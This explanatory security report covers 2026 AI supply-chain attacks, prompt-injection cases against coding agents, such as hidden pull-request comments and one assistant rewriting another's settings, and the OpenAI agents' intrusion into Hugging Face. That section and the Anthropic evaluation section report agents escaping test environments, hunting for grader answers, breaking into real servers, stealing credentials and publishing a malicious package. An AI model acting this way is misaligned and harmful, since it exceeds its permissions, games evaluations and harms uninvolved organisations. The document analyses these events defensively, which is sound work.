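The malware also tried to read the database in which a LiteLLM gateway stores its owner's keys to AI providers. A company that runs such a gateway has in effect built its own small integration broker. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

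### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a free toolkit for building AI agents. Endor Labs detected each within three minutes, according to its report *agent-framework compromised*. PyPI removed the first after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded the second, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The attacker could therefore still publish under Microsoft's name after PyPI had blocked the first version.

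TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads from the package's normal rate of 287 an hour. That covers only the first version, and including the second brings the total to nearly 190:

287 × (31 + 8) ÷ 60 ≈ 187

This assumes that developers download the package at an even rate, but the number was clearly far smaller than for LiteLLM, and quick detection limited the damage.

The malware again used a Python startup file and copied stored secrets, but it also tried to obtain new ones. Cloud services let a build system prove its identity and request a short-lived token instead of storing a permanent key. Malware inside the build system can make the same request. The attempts may not have succeeded, since Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports no confirmation that any cloud service issued a token.

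Replacing the stored keys doesn't cancel tokens that a cloud service has already issued. StepSecurity advises victims to isolate and rebuild affected machines before using Python on them again, and to review what each build system may request. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, recommends installing packages from an internal store of approved versions, deleting each build environment after use, and blocking connections to unapproved addresses. Blocking those connections would have stopped this malware from sending anything out, but a company has to keep the list of approved addresses up to date.

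GitHub's advisory did not link the attack to any known campaign, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*. At the end of November, Microsoft still couldn't say when it would reopen the framework's code repository, as ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports.

### The dispute over MCP's software kits

In each of these attacks, someone put hostile code into a package, but in April 2026 the company OX Security argued that the official software kits for MCP, the standard that connects AI models to tools, were dangerous as published.

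The argument concerns MCP servers that run on the same machine as the AI application. To start one, the application gives the kit a terminal command, which the kit runs without checking whether it starts an MCP server or does something else, such as deleting a folder. OX Security noticed this in GPT Researcher, a tool whose users could add their own MCP servers. Any command a user entered ran on the machine that hosted the tool, even if no MCP server started and the user saw an error.

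ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports OX Security's claim that it ran commands on six companies' live services and obtained ten entries for serious flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OX Security estimates that 200,000 servers are at risk. It wants the kits fixed because tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find the problem. The article says Anthropic called the behaviour expected, and not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the settings file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection, and said that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

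Anthropic's position is reasonable for an application on someone's own computer. This kind of connection is meant to start local programs, and a person who can edit the settings could run the same command without MCP, so they gain no new authority. The kit's makers also can't predict which programs a developer will legitimately need.

The argument about permission fails when the application runs on a company's server and strangers can use it. An attacker can then enter a command and approve it without the company being asked. This makes the application a confused deputy, because it uses the company's authority to run the attacker's command.

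The case of LiteLLM, one of the affected products, partly supports each side. An attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to reach the flaw, and LiteLLM fixed it by requiring an administrator's role, without any change to MCP. This supports Anthropic's view that developers can secure their products. But before the fix, an employee with an ordinary key could have run commands on a gateway that held the whole company's keys to AI providers. LiteLLM's developers build such gateways for a living and still missed the problem, which supports OX Security's view that many others would too.

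The estimate of 200,000 servers is less persuasive. OX Security demonstrated the attack on six services, and a server that uses the kit is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command. OX Security also sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

OX Security still has the better argument about what to do next, because expected behaviour can be a dangerous default. The kits could refuse to run a command unless the developer had listed the program in advance, and developers could turn this check off for applications that run on a person's own computer. Some developers would find the check annoying, and some would turn it off without thinking, but the rest would be safe even if they had never heard of the problem.

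## Text on one platform that commands an agent on another

An attacker can sometimes turn an agent's access against its user by putting text where the agent will read it, without stealing a key or tampering with a package. In July 2026, Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed how this could happen in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where companies keep code and related documents. An attacker with access to one project could hide instructions in a proposed code change. A reviewer's AI assistant would then follow them and copy a confidential page to a place where the attacker could read it.

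### A comment that only the agent sees

Developers propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which includes a written description. Azure DevOps allows HTML comments in these descriptions. Web browsers don't display the comments, so a reviewer reading the description on the website won't notice them, but a program that requests the description receives them with the rest of the text.

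Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read and operate Azure DevOps with its user's permissions. Suppose an appliance firm pays a contractor to write the display code for its oven timer. The contractor can open only the timer project, but the lead engineer can also open the project for next year's ovens. The contractor opens a pull request with a small, sensible change and hides instructions in a comment in the description. When the engineer asks a coding assistant to review the pull request, the MCP server passes on the whole description, including the comment that the engineer doesn't see.

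According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), the agent in Manifold's test next started a pipeline, an automated job that builds or tests code, in a different project. It then read a confidential wiki page that the attacker had no right to open and posted the page as a comment on the pull request. Manifold says the same method could reach source code and stored secrets. The attack worked with both GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

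The agent is the confused deputy because it used the reviewer's authority for the attacker. Azure DevOps checked each request correctly, because the reviewer was entitled to run that pipeline, read that page and post that comment.

With Claude Code, the attack crosses between organisations even though both projects were on the same service, because the hidden text travels from Microsoft's platform to Anthropic's model and the model's commands travel back. The crossing is less clear with Copilot, since Microsoft owns both the assistant and the platform, but the attack works the same way.

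The attack works only if the reviewer has more access than the attacker, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior. The agent must also be able to use its tools without asking for approval, and Manifold had turned approval requests off for its test. With them on, the engineer might have noticed that the pipeline was in another project and unrelated to the oven timer under review.

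If the review started automatically, nobody would be there to become suspicious. Microsoft is making automatic reviews easier to set up with a separate product, which it announced in Hellem (2026), *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos (public preview)*. The product became generally available in November, according to Microsoft's Azure DevOps blog. Manifold's finding concerns the MCP server and doesn't show that this product has the same flaw.

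### Who could have stopped each step

Microsoft, the assistant's developer and the appliance firm would each have had a chance to stop the contractor.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor hides a comment in the description | Microsoft, which runs the website | Show hidden comments to reviewers |
| The MCP server passes on the raw description | Microsoft, which wrote the server | Remove hidden comments, or mark the description as untrusted |
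| The assistant obeys the comment | The developer of the assistant's model | Train the model to ignore such commands, which works only some of the time |
| The assistant reaches into another project | The appliance firm | Limit its token to the timer project, or require approval for each action |
| The assistant posts the confidential page | The appliance firm | Give a reviewing agent no tool for posting comments |

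Microsoft had already built a defence for the second step into its server: spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The tools that fetch wiki pages and build logs used it, but the tool that fetches pull requests did not. Developers have to remember to include the markers in each new tool, and users can't easily tell when they are missing.

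Adding them would have made the attack harder but not impossible. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks that start with planted text, points out that defences of this kind depend on the model having learnt to respect the markers. A token limited to the timer project is more dependable, because Azure DevOps would block access to the other project whatever the model had been led to do. But an engineer who reviews code for ten projects may then need ten tokens, which is less convenient than having a single broad one.

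Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and pointed out that the attacker needs permission to write to a project and that someone else has to run an AI tool on the result. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Reviewing the changes doesn't help much, because a careful engineer could read the whole description on the website and still miss the hidden comment. To find it, a customer would have to search the raw text of its pull requests. It could also check its agents' logs for reviews that ran pipelines or opened wikis in other projects.

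Microsoft had not released a fix by 21 July, when The Hacker News found the gap still in the server's current code. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), an announcement from 5 August, doesn't mention the flaw. It says that Microsoft had reorganised the tools in the local server, which customers run themselves, to match those in the version it hosts. Manifold tested only the local server, and traced the fault to the server's code, not to how agents connect to it. The Hacker News infers from this that the hosted version would be exposed too. In August, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor could not yet connect to the hosted version, so their users still depended on the local one. A company that uses either version should check how it handles descriptions before relying on the markers.

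Other vendors' products have had similar flaws. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs used a public issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub to make an agent read a private repository and publish what it found. Microsoft later found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the assistant inside GitHub workflows, could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed text from outsiders. The action could hide secrets from the shell commands it ran, but there were other ways to expose them.

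### One assistant that changes another's settings

In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could pass from one vendor's coding assistant to another through their settings files. He had previously used planted text to make GitHub Copilot change its own settings so that it no longer asked for approval. Some vendors then stopped their assistants from changing their own settings without permission. But Willison (2025) points out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that this doesn't protect a developer who runs several assistants on the same machine, because each can change the others' settings.

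Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger's original post, describes an attack that starts with Copilot and ends with Claude Code:

1. Copilot reads the planted text while working on a project.
2. It adds a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's settings. It can also rewrite the file of standing instructions that Claude Code follows.
3. The developer opens Claude Code, which loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code.
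4. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings in return.

A rule that forbids an agent from changing its own settings would not stop this attack, because Copilot changed only Claude Code's settings. Claude Code loaded those settings from the usual place. Both assistants typically run under the developer's account, so the computer treats an edit by Copilot as an edit by the developer. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to make Claude Code accept the developer's changes and reject Copilot's.

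Rehberger suggests that assistants should propose changes to files before making them. If that is too disruptive, they should at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot, as the names of settings files often do. This rule is simple and doesn't require Microsoft to keep a list of every other vendor's settings, but it would miss some instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, whose names don't start with a dot. Vendors could also keep settings where other assistants can't reach them, but that would make it harder for teams to share settings along with their code.

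Rehberger reported the attack to Microsoft, which decided it was not severe enough to need an immediate fix but said it might improve its protections. Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that the technique still worked even as assistants got better at protecting their own settings. Both researchers were demonstrating the technique. Criminals did use assistants' settings files in the 2026 attacks on Microsoft's repositories, but they put malware there themselves and didn't need one assistant to alter another's settings.

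### Commands relayed by another agent

Copilot and Claude Code never communicated directly in Rehberger's attack, but many newer systems let agents send each other requests. A model might be less suspicious of a request from another agent than of one from a stranger. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) with 18 models released between November 2024 and July 2025, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

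The researchers tried to make each model install malware that would give them control of a test computer. They delivered the command in three ways. In the first test, a person typed it to an agent that could run commands on the computer. In the second, they hid it in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and an ordinary user asked the agent a question that led it to read the document. The third test used the same kind of document but two agents. The agent that read the document couldn't run commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

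| How the command arrived | Models that ran it | Models that never did |
|---|---|---|
| From a person | 17 of 18 | Llama 4 |
| In a document | 15 of 18 | Llama 4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 | None |

The abstract emphasises that models ran the command for another agent after refusing it from a person or a document. Three models did this, but only Llama 4 had refused the command from a person. The other 17 already resisted so little that they could hardly do worse when the request came from an agent.

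The scoring was also strict. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the malicious request up to three times each, and a model failed if it ran the malware even once. That is reasonable in security, where an attacker can usually try again, but it is a poor measure of how often an attack would work. The most effective version on its own worked on about 78% of models when it came in a document and on all of them when it came from another agent. Relaying the request through another agent therefore made a difference beyond giving the attacker more attempts.

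It's less clear that the difference was due to trust. When the command came from a person or a document, the pushy text around it demanded immediate action or told the model to ignore what it knew. The second agent in the relay received the command without that text, and its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. Some models may have refused the earlier requests because the pushy text looked suspicious rather than because of who sent them. A cleaner test would give one agent the same bare command twice, labelled once as coming from a person and once as coming from another agent.

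Another explanation, suggested by Lupinacci and colleagues, is that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the first test, five models recognised that the command was malicious and ran it anyway. The researchers then gave three of the models a much narrower tool, meant only to check whether another computer responds. The attack still worked when the command came from a person or a document, because the models added it to the address they were supposed to check. When another agent relayed the command, the attack failed because all three models picked out the address and dropped the rest. This difference is hard to explain if models simply trust other agents more than people.

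The relay also worked when the researchers replaced this tool with a file-search program that has an option to run other commands. A developer who wants to limit an agent should therefore check everything a tool can do, not just what it is for.

These experiments used two agents that had the same owner and ran in one laboratory, with only a brief instruction to work securely. Lupinacci and colleagues expect the problem to extend to agents that belong to different organisations, but they didn't test such agents. A company might also configure its agent to reject commands from outsiders, which would make a relay harder than in the laboratory.

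### Newer systems and protocols

The 2026 evidence covers larger and more realistic groups of agents. Wu and Gong found large differences between newer models in their workflow tests, which involved no attacker, so the choice of model may matter a lot when work passes between agents.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a two-week exercise in which 20 AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Some researchers used the agents normally and others tried to make them misbehave. Across the 11 cases described, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

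Microsoft Research went further by studying agents with different users, on an internal platform where more than 100 agents were always running, each tied to a particular person. It looked for failures that arise only when agents interact. The platform was isolated from the outside and one company ran it, so it still lacked a boundary between organisations.

Commercial products can have similar weaknesses. According to Okta, the security company AppOmni disclosed one in October 2025 in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of AI agents for office work. An attacker could use an agent with few permissions to recruit more powerful agents and take data. The agents could discover one another, which is useful for dividing up work but also meant that limiting one agent's permissions didn't limit what it could get done through the others.

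Changes to the protocols that connect agents to other systems have not solved this problem. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision of MCP moved responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to the developers who use it. Kale, who builds systems that connect agents to companies' tools, warns that security products that monitor only network traffic will miss some of the resulting attacks.

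The revision's tighter rules make a stolen credential less useful, but the agent in the Azure DevOps attack used the reviewer's own credential at the service that credential was meant for. A protocol can establish which agent sent a request, but not who wrote the text that led the agent to send it.

### Counting the attacks that spread

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 to measure how attacks based on planted text have developed. They divided each attack into up to seven stages, from the first planted text to the final harm. In one stage, which they call lateral movement, the attack spreads from its starting point to other agents, users, applications or systems.

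| Period | Cases | Cases that spread | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 | 38% |

The first such attack to spread was Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. The worm was an email containing instructions for an AI email assistant. The assistant stored the email with the user's other mail and later retrieved it while writing a reply. It then followed the instructions and copied them into the reply, which carried them to the recipient's assistant. Unlike ordinary worms, Morris II needed neither a software flaw nor a person to run a program.

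Some of the later cases used text on one company's platform to control an agent made by another. In one, a ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work, led the coding assistant Cursor to leak credentials. In another, an issue on GitHub led Perplexity's Comet browser to take messages from Gmail and send phishing messages. GitHub, Comet and Gmail all belonged to different companies.

The figures are weak evidence of a trend. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and researchers may have become more interested in attacks that spread. The numbers are also small. If one more of the 12 cases from 2024 had involved such an attack, that year's share would have been 33%, close to the share for the following period. The figures do show that researchers have found several different ways for such attacks to spread.

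The count also doesn't match the definition of an ecosystem-level attack. In three of the eight recent cases, an agent used permissions it already had to extend the attack, as when a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to control household devices and start surveillance through Zoom. But the count leaves out ForcedLeak, in which text that a stranger entered in a web form led Salesforce's agents to leak customer records. The data left Salesforce, but the planted text didn't spread to another agent or application.

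Most of the eight recent cases were researchers' demonstrations. According to Brodt and colleagues, planted text first caused a real financial loss in November 2024, when someone posing as an administrator persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That attack didn't spread. As of late July 2026, no one had publicly reported a real attack using Manifold's method.

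The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. Logs may at least show a stolen token being used from an unfamiliar address, as they did in the Drift thefts. When planted text controls an agent, the logs show the usual agent using its usual credential to do things its user is allowed to do. To detect this, a victim might have to compare the agent's actions with the user's requests, and many companies may not keep the records needed.

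### Limiting what planted text can change

One defence is to make the agent plan its steps before it reads anything from outsiders, and to have software hold it to that plan. If asked to review the contractor's pull request, the agent would plan to fetch the description, fetch the code and write a review. The hidden comment could still distort the review, but it could not add a step involving a pipeline or a wiki page.

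Brodt and colleagues describe a way around a fixed plan. An attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to wait for an ordinary event, such as the user saying thanks, and then act. If the instruction is still in the conversation when the agent makes its next plan, the agent may treat it as part of the user's request. A fixed plan also makes the agent less useful for work where the next step depends on what it finds, such as tracing the cause of a bug.

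Another defence compares what an agent writes with what it has read, and blocks messages that repeat suspicious instructions. This could slow a worm such as Morris II, which has to copy itself to spread, but it wouldn't have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, where the agent posted a confidential page and didn't need to repeat the comment.

Restricting an agent to a list of approved addresses can fail if the list goes out of date. Salesforce's list for its agents included a web domain whose registration had lapsed. In the ForcedLeak attack, researchers bought the domain for $5, and the agents could then send them customer records because the domain was still on the list.

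## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: an intrusion that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. The agents had left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers and broke in to get them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were its own and said so publicly the next day.

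### What the agents reached

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, so its servers open files written by strangers. The agents uploaded datasets that made these servers disclose secrets and run commands. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production servers (the machines behind the live service) and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

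From these servers, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, staff messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also used public datasets to pass stolen material to one another. Some of it was encrypted, but one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

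Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July. That total includes actions on an outside computer the agents used as a base, so it overstates their activity inside Hugging Face. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 12,700 of the actions took place on or after 11 July, when the agents were reaching the production servers. Thousands of the attempts failed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be related to this test or a similar one.

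The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the right answer by an easier form of cheating. They had read that the automatic grader would also check how they got the answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

### What each company's logs could show

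Hugging Face's logs showed which servers had run unfamiliar commands and which credentials the intruder had touched, but not who was behind the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes the intruder as a system of autonomous agents, but the company could not say which model powered them.

The logs could easily have pointed to the wrong people. One agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents also worked through an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. If the appliance firm had accidentally published its own Hugging Face token, the logs might have shown the firm uploading a malicious dataset.

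Hugging Face's investigation did turn up one clue to the real source, the network name of an OpenAI computer. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it. The name alone would not have proved the source, because an intruder might also have been attacking that computer, as these agents were.

OpenAI had recorded the agents' commands and written reasoning, some of which mentioned Hugging Face by name, but its software for monitoring such reasoning was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitors with hindsight. OpenAI also couldn't tell from its logs whether Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion or cancelled the stolen keys.

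| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Announced an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | Did not know that its agents were involved |
| 17 | Heard from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 | Still did not know the source | Received an alert about its internal systems and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 | Said it had already replaced two of the keys that OpenAI reported | Found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had stored |

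The companies made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the keys revoked, and only then learned that the keys had been part of the break-in. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was about later activity inside its own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

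### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's August report describes several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same kind of evaluation, but on-call staff decided not to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later.

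The leaders who handled the July repair didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI had much of the relevant information, but not in one place. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day comes closer to accepting fault by saying they "should have".

### What one vendor owes another

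OpenAI told Hugging Face about the stolen keys on the day it found them, but that was nine days after the agents had first read secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An AI developer can't warn others about something it hasn't detected, so a duty to warn does little good unless someone is monitoring the agents.

In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services, so account holders may depend on the services to pass the warning on. The August report still refers to one service only as "Organization 1", so that service's customers cannot tell from the report whether they should check their accounts.

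Sharing evidence is harder when the company that caused the breach holds much of it. Hugging Face had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, which probably made it more complete but also means that the two companies' accounts are not fully independent. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers in July to treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone corroborated it, since the story also advertised how capable OpenAI's models were. The main facts now have good support. Hugging Face had described an intrusion by agents, with stolen credentials and movement across its servers, before OpenAI said anything.

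Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own evidence. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face did not name the providers. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security teams, though such access would help in the first hours of an investigation only if a company had it before the breach.

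Neither company's account gives the cost of the repairs. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and pay specialists, and it asked its users to replace their tokens as a precaution. OpenAI describes helping with the investigation and providing access to its models, but doesn't mention paying any of Hugging Face's costs. The victim of an ordinary break-in usually has nobody to bill, but OpenAI is a large company that has admitted its part, so there is a stronger case that it should pay, whether or not a contract or a court requires it.

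### Who checks the company's account

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to validate its findings and asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted otherwise.

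The bigger limitation is the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This excludes the warnings in May and June and the response after 19 July. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish why OpenAI's staff didn't stop the agents sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to the models and their training data.

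On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The incidents were not necessarily successful break-ins, and no court has tested the allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

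### What both companies committed to

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let datasets run code and tightened the rules on what can run on its servers. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its tests and tighter limits on internet access. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of tool-using agents during training and evaluation if their models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

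California's complaint alleges that an agent left its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is right, either OpenAI didn't class the alert as severe or staff missed the rule's deadline.

Most of OpenAI's commitments aim to prevent another escape. For companies that are attacked, the August report says only that a new procedure will determine who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". It doesn't set a deadline.

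### The package from Anthropic's evaluation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left them connected.

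In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company. It found setup instructions that named a Python package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the security company's systems.

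Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In Anthropic's three incidents, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing until it contacted them on 27 July, three days after its review identified the incidents. They learned of the intrusions only because OpenAI's accident had prompted Anthropic to check.

Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although it thought Irregular could also have caught the problem. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The wrong instructions support that view, but Anthropic has an interest in reaching it, and the package is harder to explain that way. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges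 that the model went further than it should have.

### Whether "attack" is the right word

The three conditions for an ecosystem-level attack (crossing, trust and visibility) concern the attack's path, not its motive. If OpenAI is treated as the attacker, its own systems don't count towards the crossing condition, but the path still ran through the Modal customer's application and Hugging Face.

The incident meets the trust condition less clearly. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but the published accounts don't suggest that this gave the agents any access. The agents used other people's tokens and previously unknown software flaws, and exploiting a flaw doesn't require trust between companies. Later steps did depend on trust, because outside services accepted Hugging Face's keys from the agents. The incident meets the visibility condition most clearly, since the two companies had to compare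 stolen keys to discover that they were investigating the same event.

Hugging Face had to make the same repairs as it would have after a deliberate theft, whether or not the agents' behaviour counts as intent. The usual objection to calling the intrusion an attack is that an attacker must mean harm, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission to do this, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

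The Hugging Face intrusion can therefore fairly be called an attack, but it is harder to say who the attacker was. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, and an agent can't pay for repairs or answer a subpoena. But people at OpenAI decided to run the evaluation with reduced safeguards and to let it continue after the June alert, so the company is responsible for the intrusion.

Unlike in an ordinary theft, the source was known, so OpenAI could search its own systems for stolen material. It also removed files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face still couldn't safely keep the old keys in use, because some had passed through public datasets where others could have copied them.

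## What contracts between vendors can and cannot settle

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face when its agents broke in, but the published accounts don't mention any contract that decides who pays for the repairs. Companies that connect their systems can agree in advance on who would pay. A contract can also require a supplier to guard its customers' keys, cancel them after a theft and warn the people affected. The main limit is that a contract binds only the companies that signed it. Vercel, for example, had not signed one with the supplier whose stolen token the intruder used to get in.

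### Clauses and the steps they affect

| Clause | Step of an attack it affects | How a buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens | What a thief can read, and for how long | Look up the app's permissions in the administrator's console |
| Secure storage of credentials | The theft of the tokens | Ask for an outside tester's report that covers the token store |
| Duty to revoke | The use of stolen tokens | Have the supplier cancel a test account's token, then try to use it |
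| Notice deadline | How long other exposed keys go on working | Hold a drill on a weekend |
| Keeping and sharing logs | Working out what the thief took | Request an old log for one's own account |
| Right to audit | None directly, but an audit can expose broken promises | Use the right, or read a shared auditor's report |
| Duties passed on to subcontractors | A theft from the supplier's own supplier | Ask who the subcontractors are and what they signed |
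| Liability cap, indemnity and insurance | None; these divide the cost afterwards | Read the limits and exclusions |

The revocation test takes little effort and may reveal unexpected problems. Composio found that some services give a broker no way to cancel a token, and a contract between the broker and its customer can't change that. The clause should therefore also require the broker to list the connections it cannot cancel.

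A vendor's contractual duty to revoke keys doesn't cover keys that somebody else issued. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni says some keys taken in the Drift thefts seem to keep working until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and an extortion demand, and BleepingComputer's sources linked the attack to data from the Drift thefts. A buyer could ask its supplier to search stolen records for such keys and tell their owners, as Cloudflare did without being asked.

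Contracts should specify how long vendors keep logs, and a year is a more sensible minimum than 90 days. If Salesloft had kept its GitHub logs for 90 days and started looking on 26 August 2025, the oldest entry would have dated from 28 May, and most of an intrusion that ran from March to June would have been missing.

Sharing logs is harder, because a company that expects lawsuits has reason to keep its findings private. Thieves took data belonging to at least 165 organisations, including Ticketmaster, from Snowflake's cloud platform. In the litigation that followed, a judge had to order Ticketmaster to hand over material about its investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for its conduct over these requests, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. A contract could avoid some of this by promising each customer the raw logs for its own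 account within a day or two, even if access to the investigation report is still in dispute.

Few buyers can fully use a right to audit. The appliance firm can't send inspectors to 20 suppliers, and a supplier with thousands of customers couldn't host inspectors from all of them. Most buyers rely on one outside auditor's report, which covers only the systems the auditor examined. An auditor of Composio might well have examined the token store but skipped the tool the intruder got in through, an internal one that reported broken connectors.

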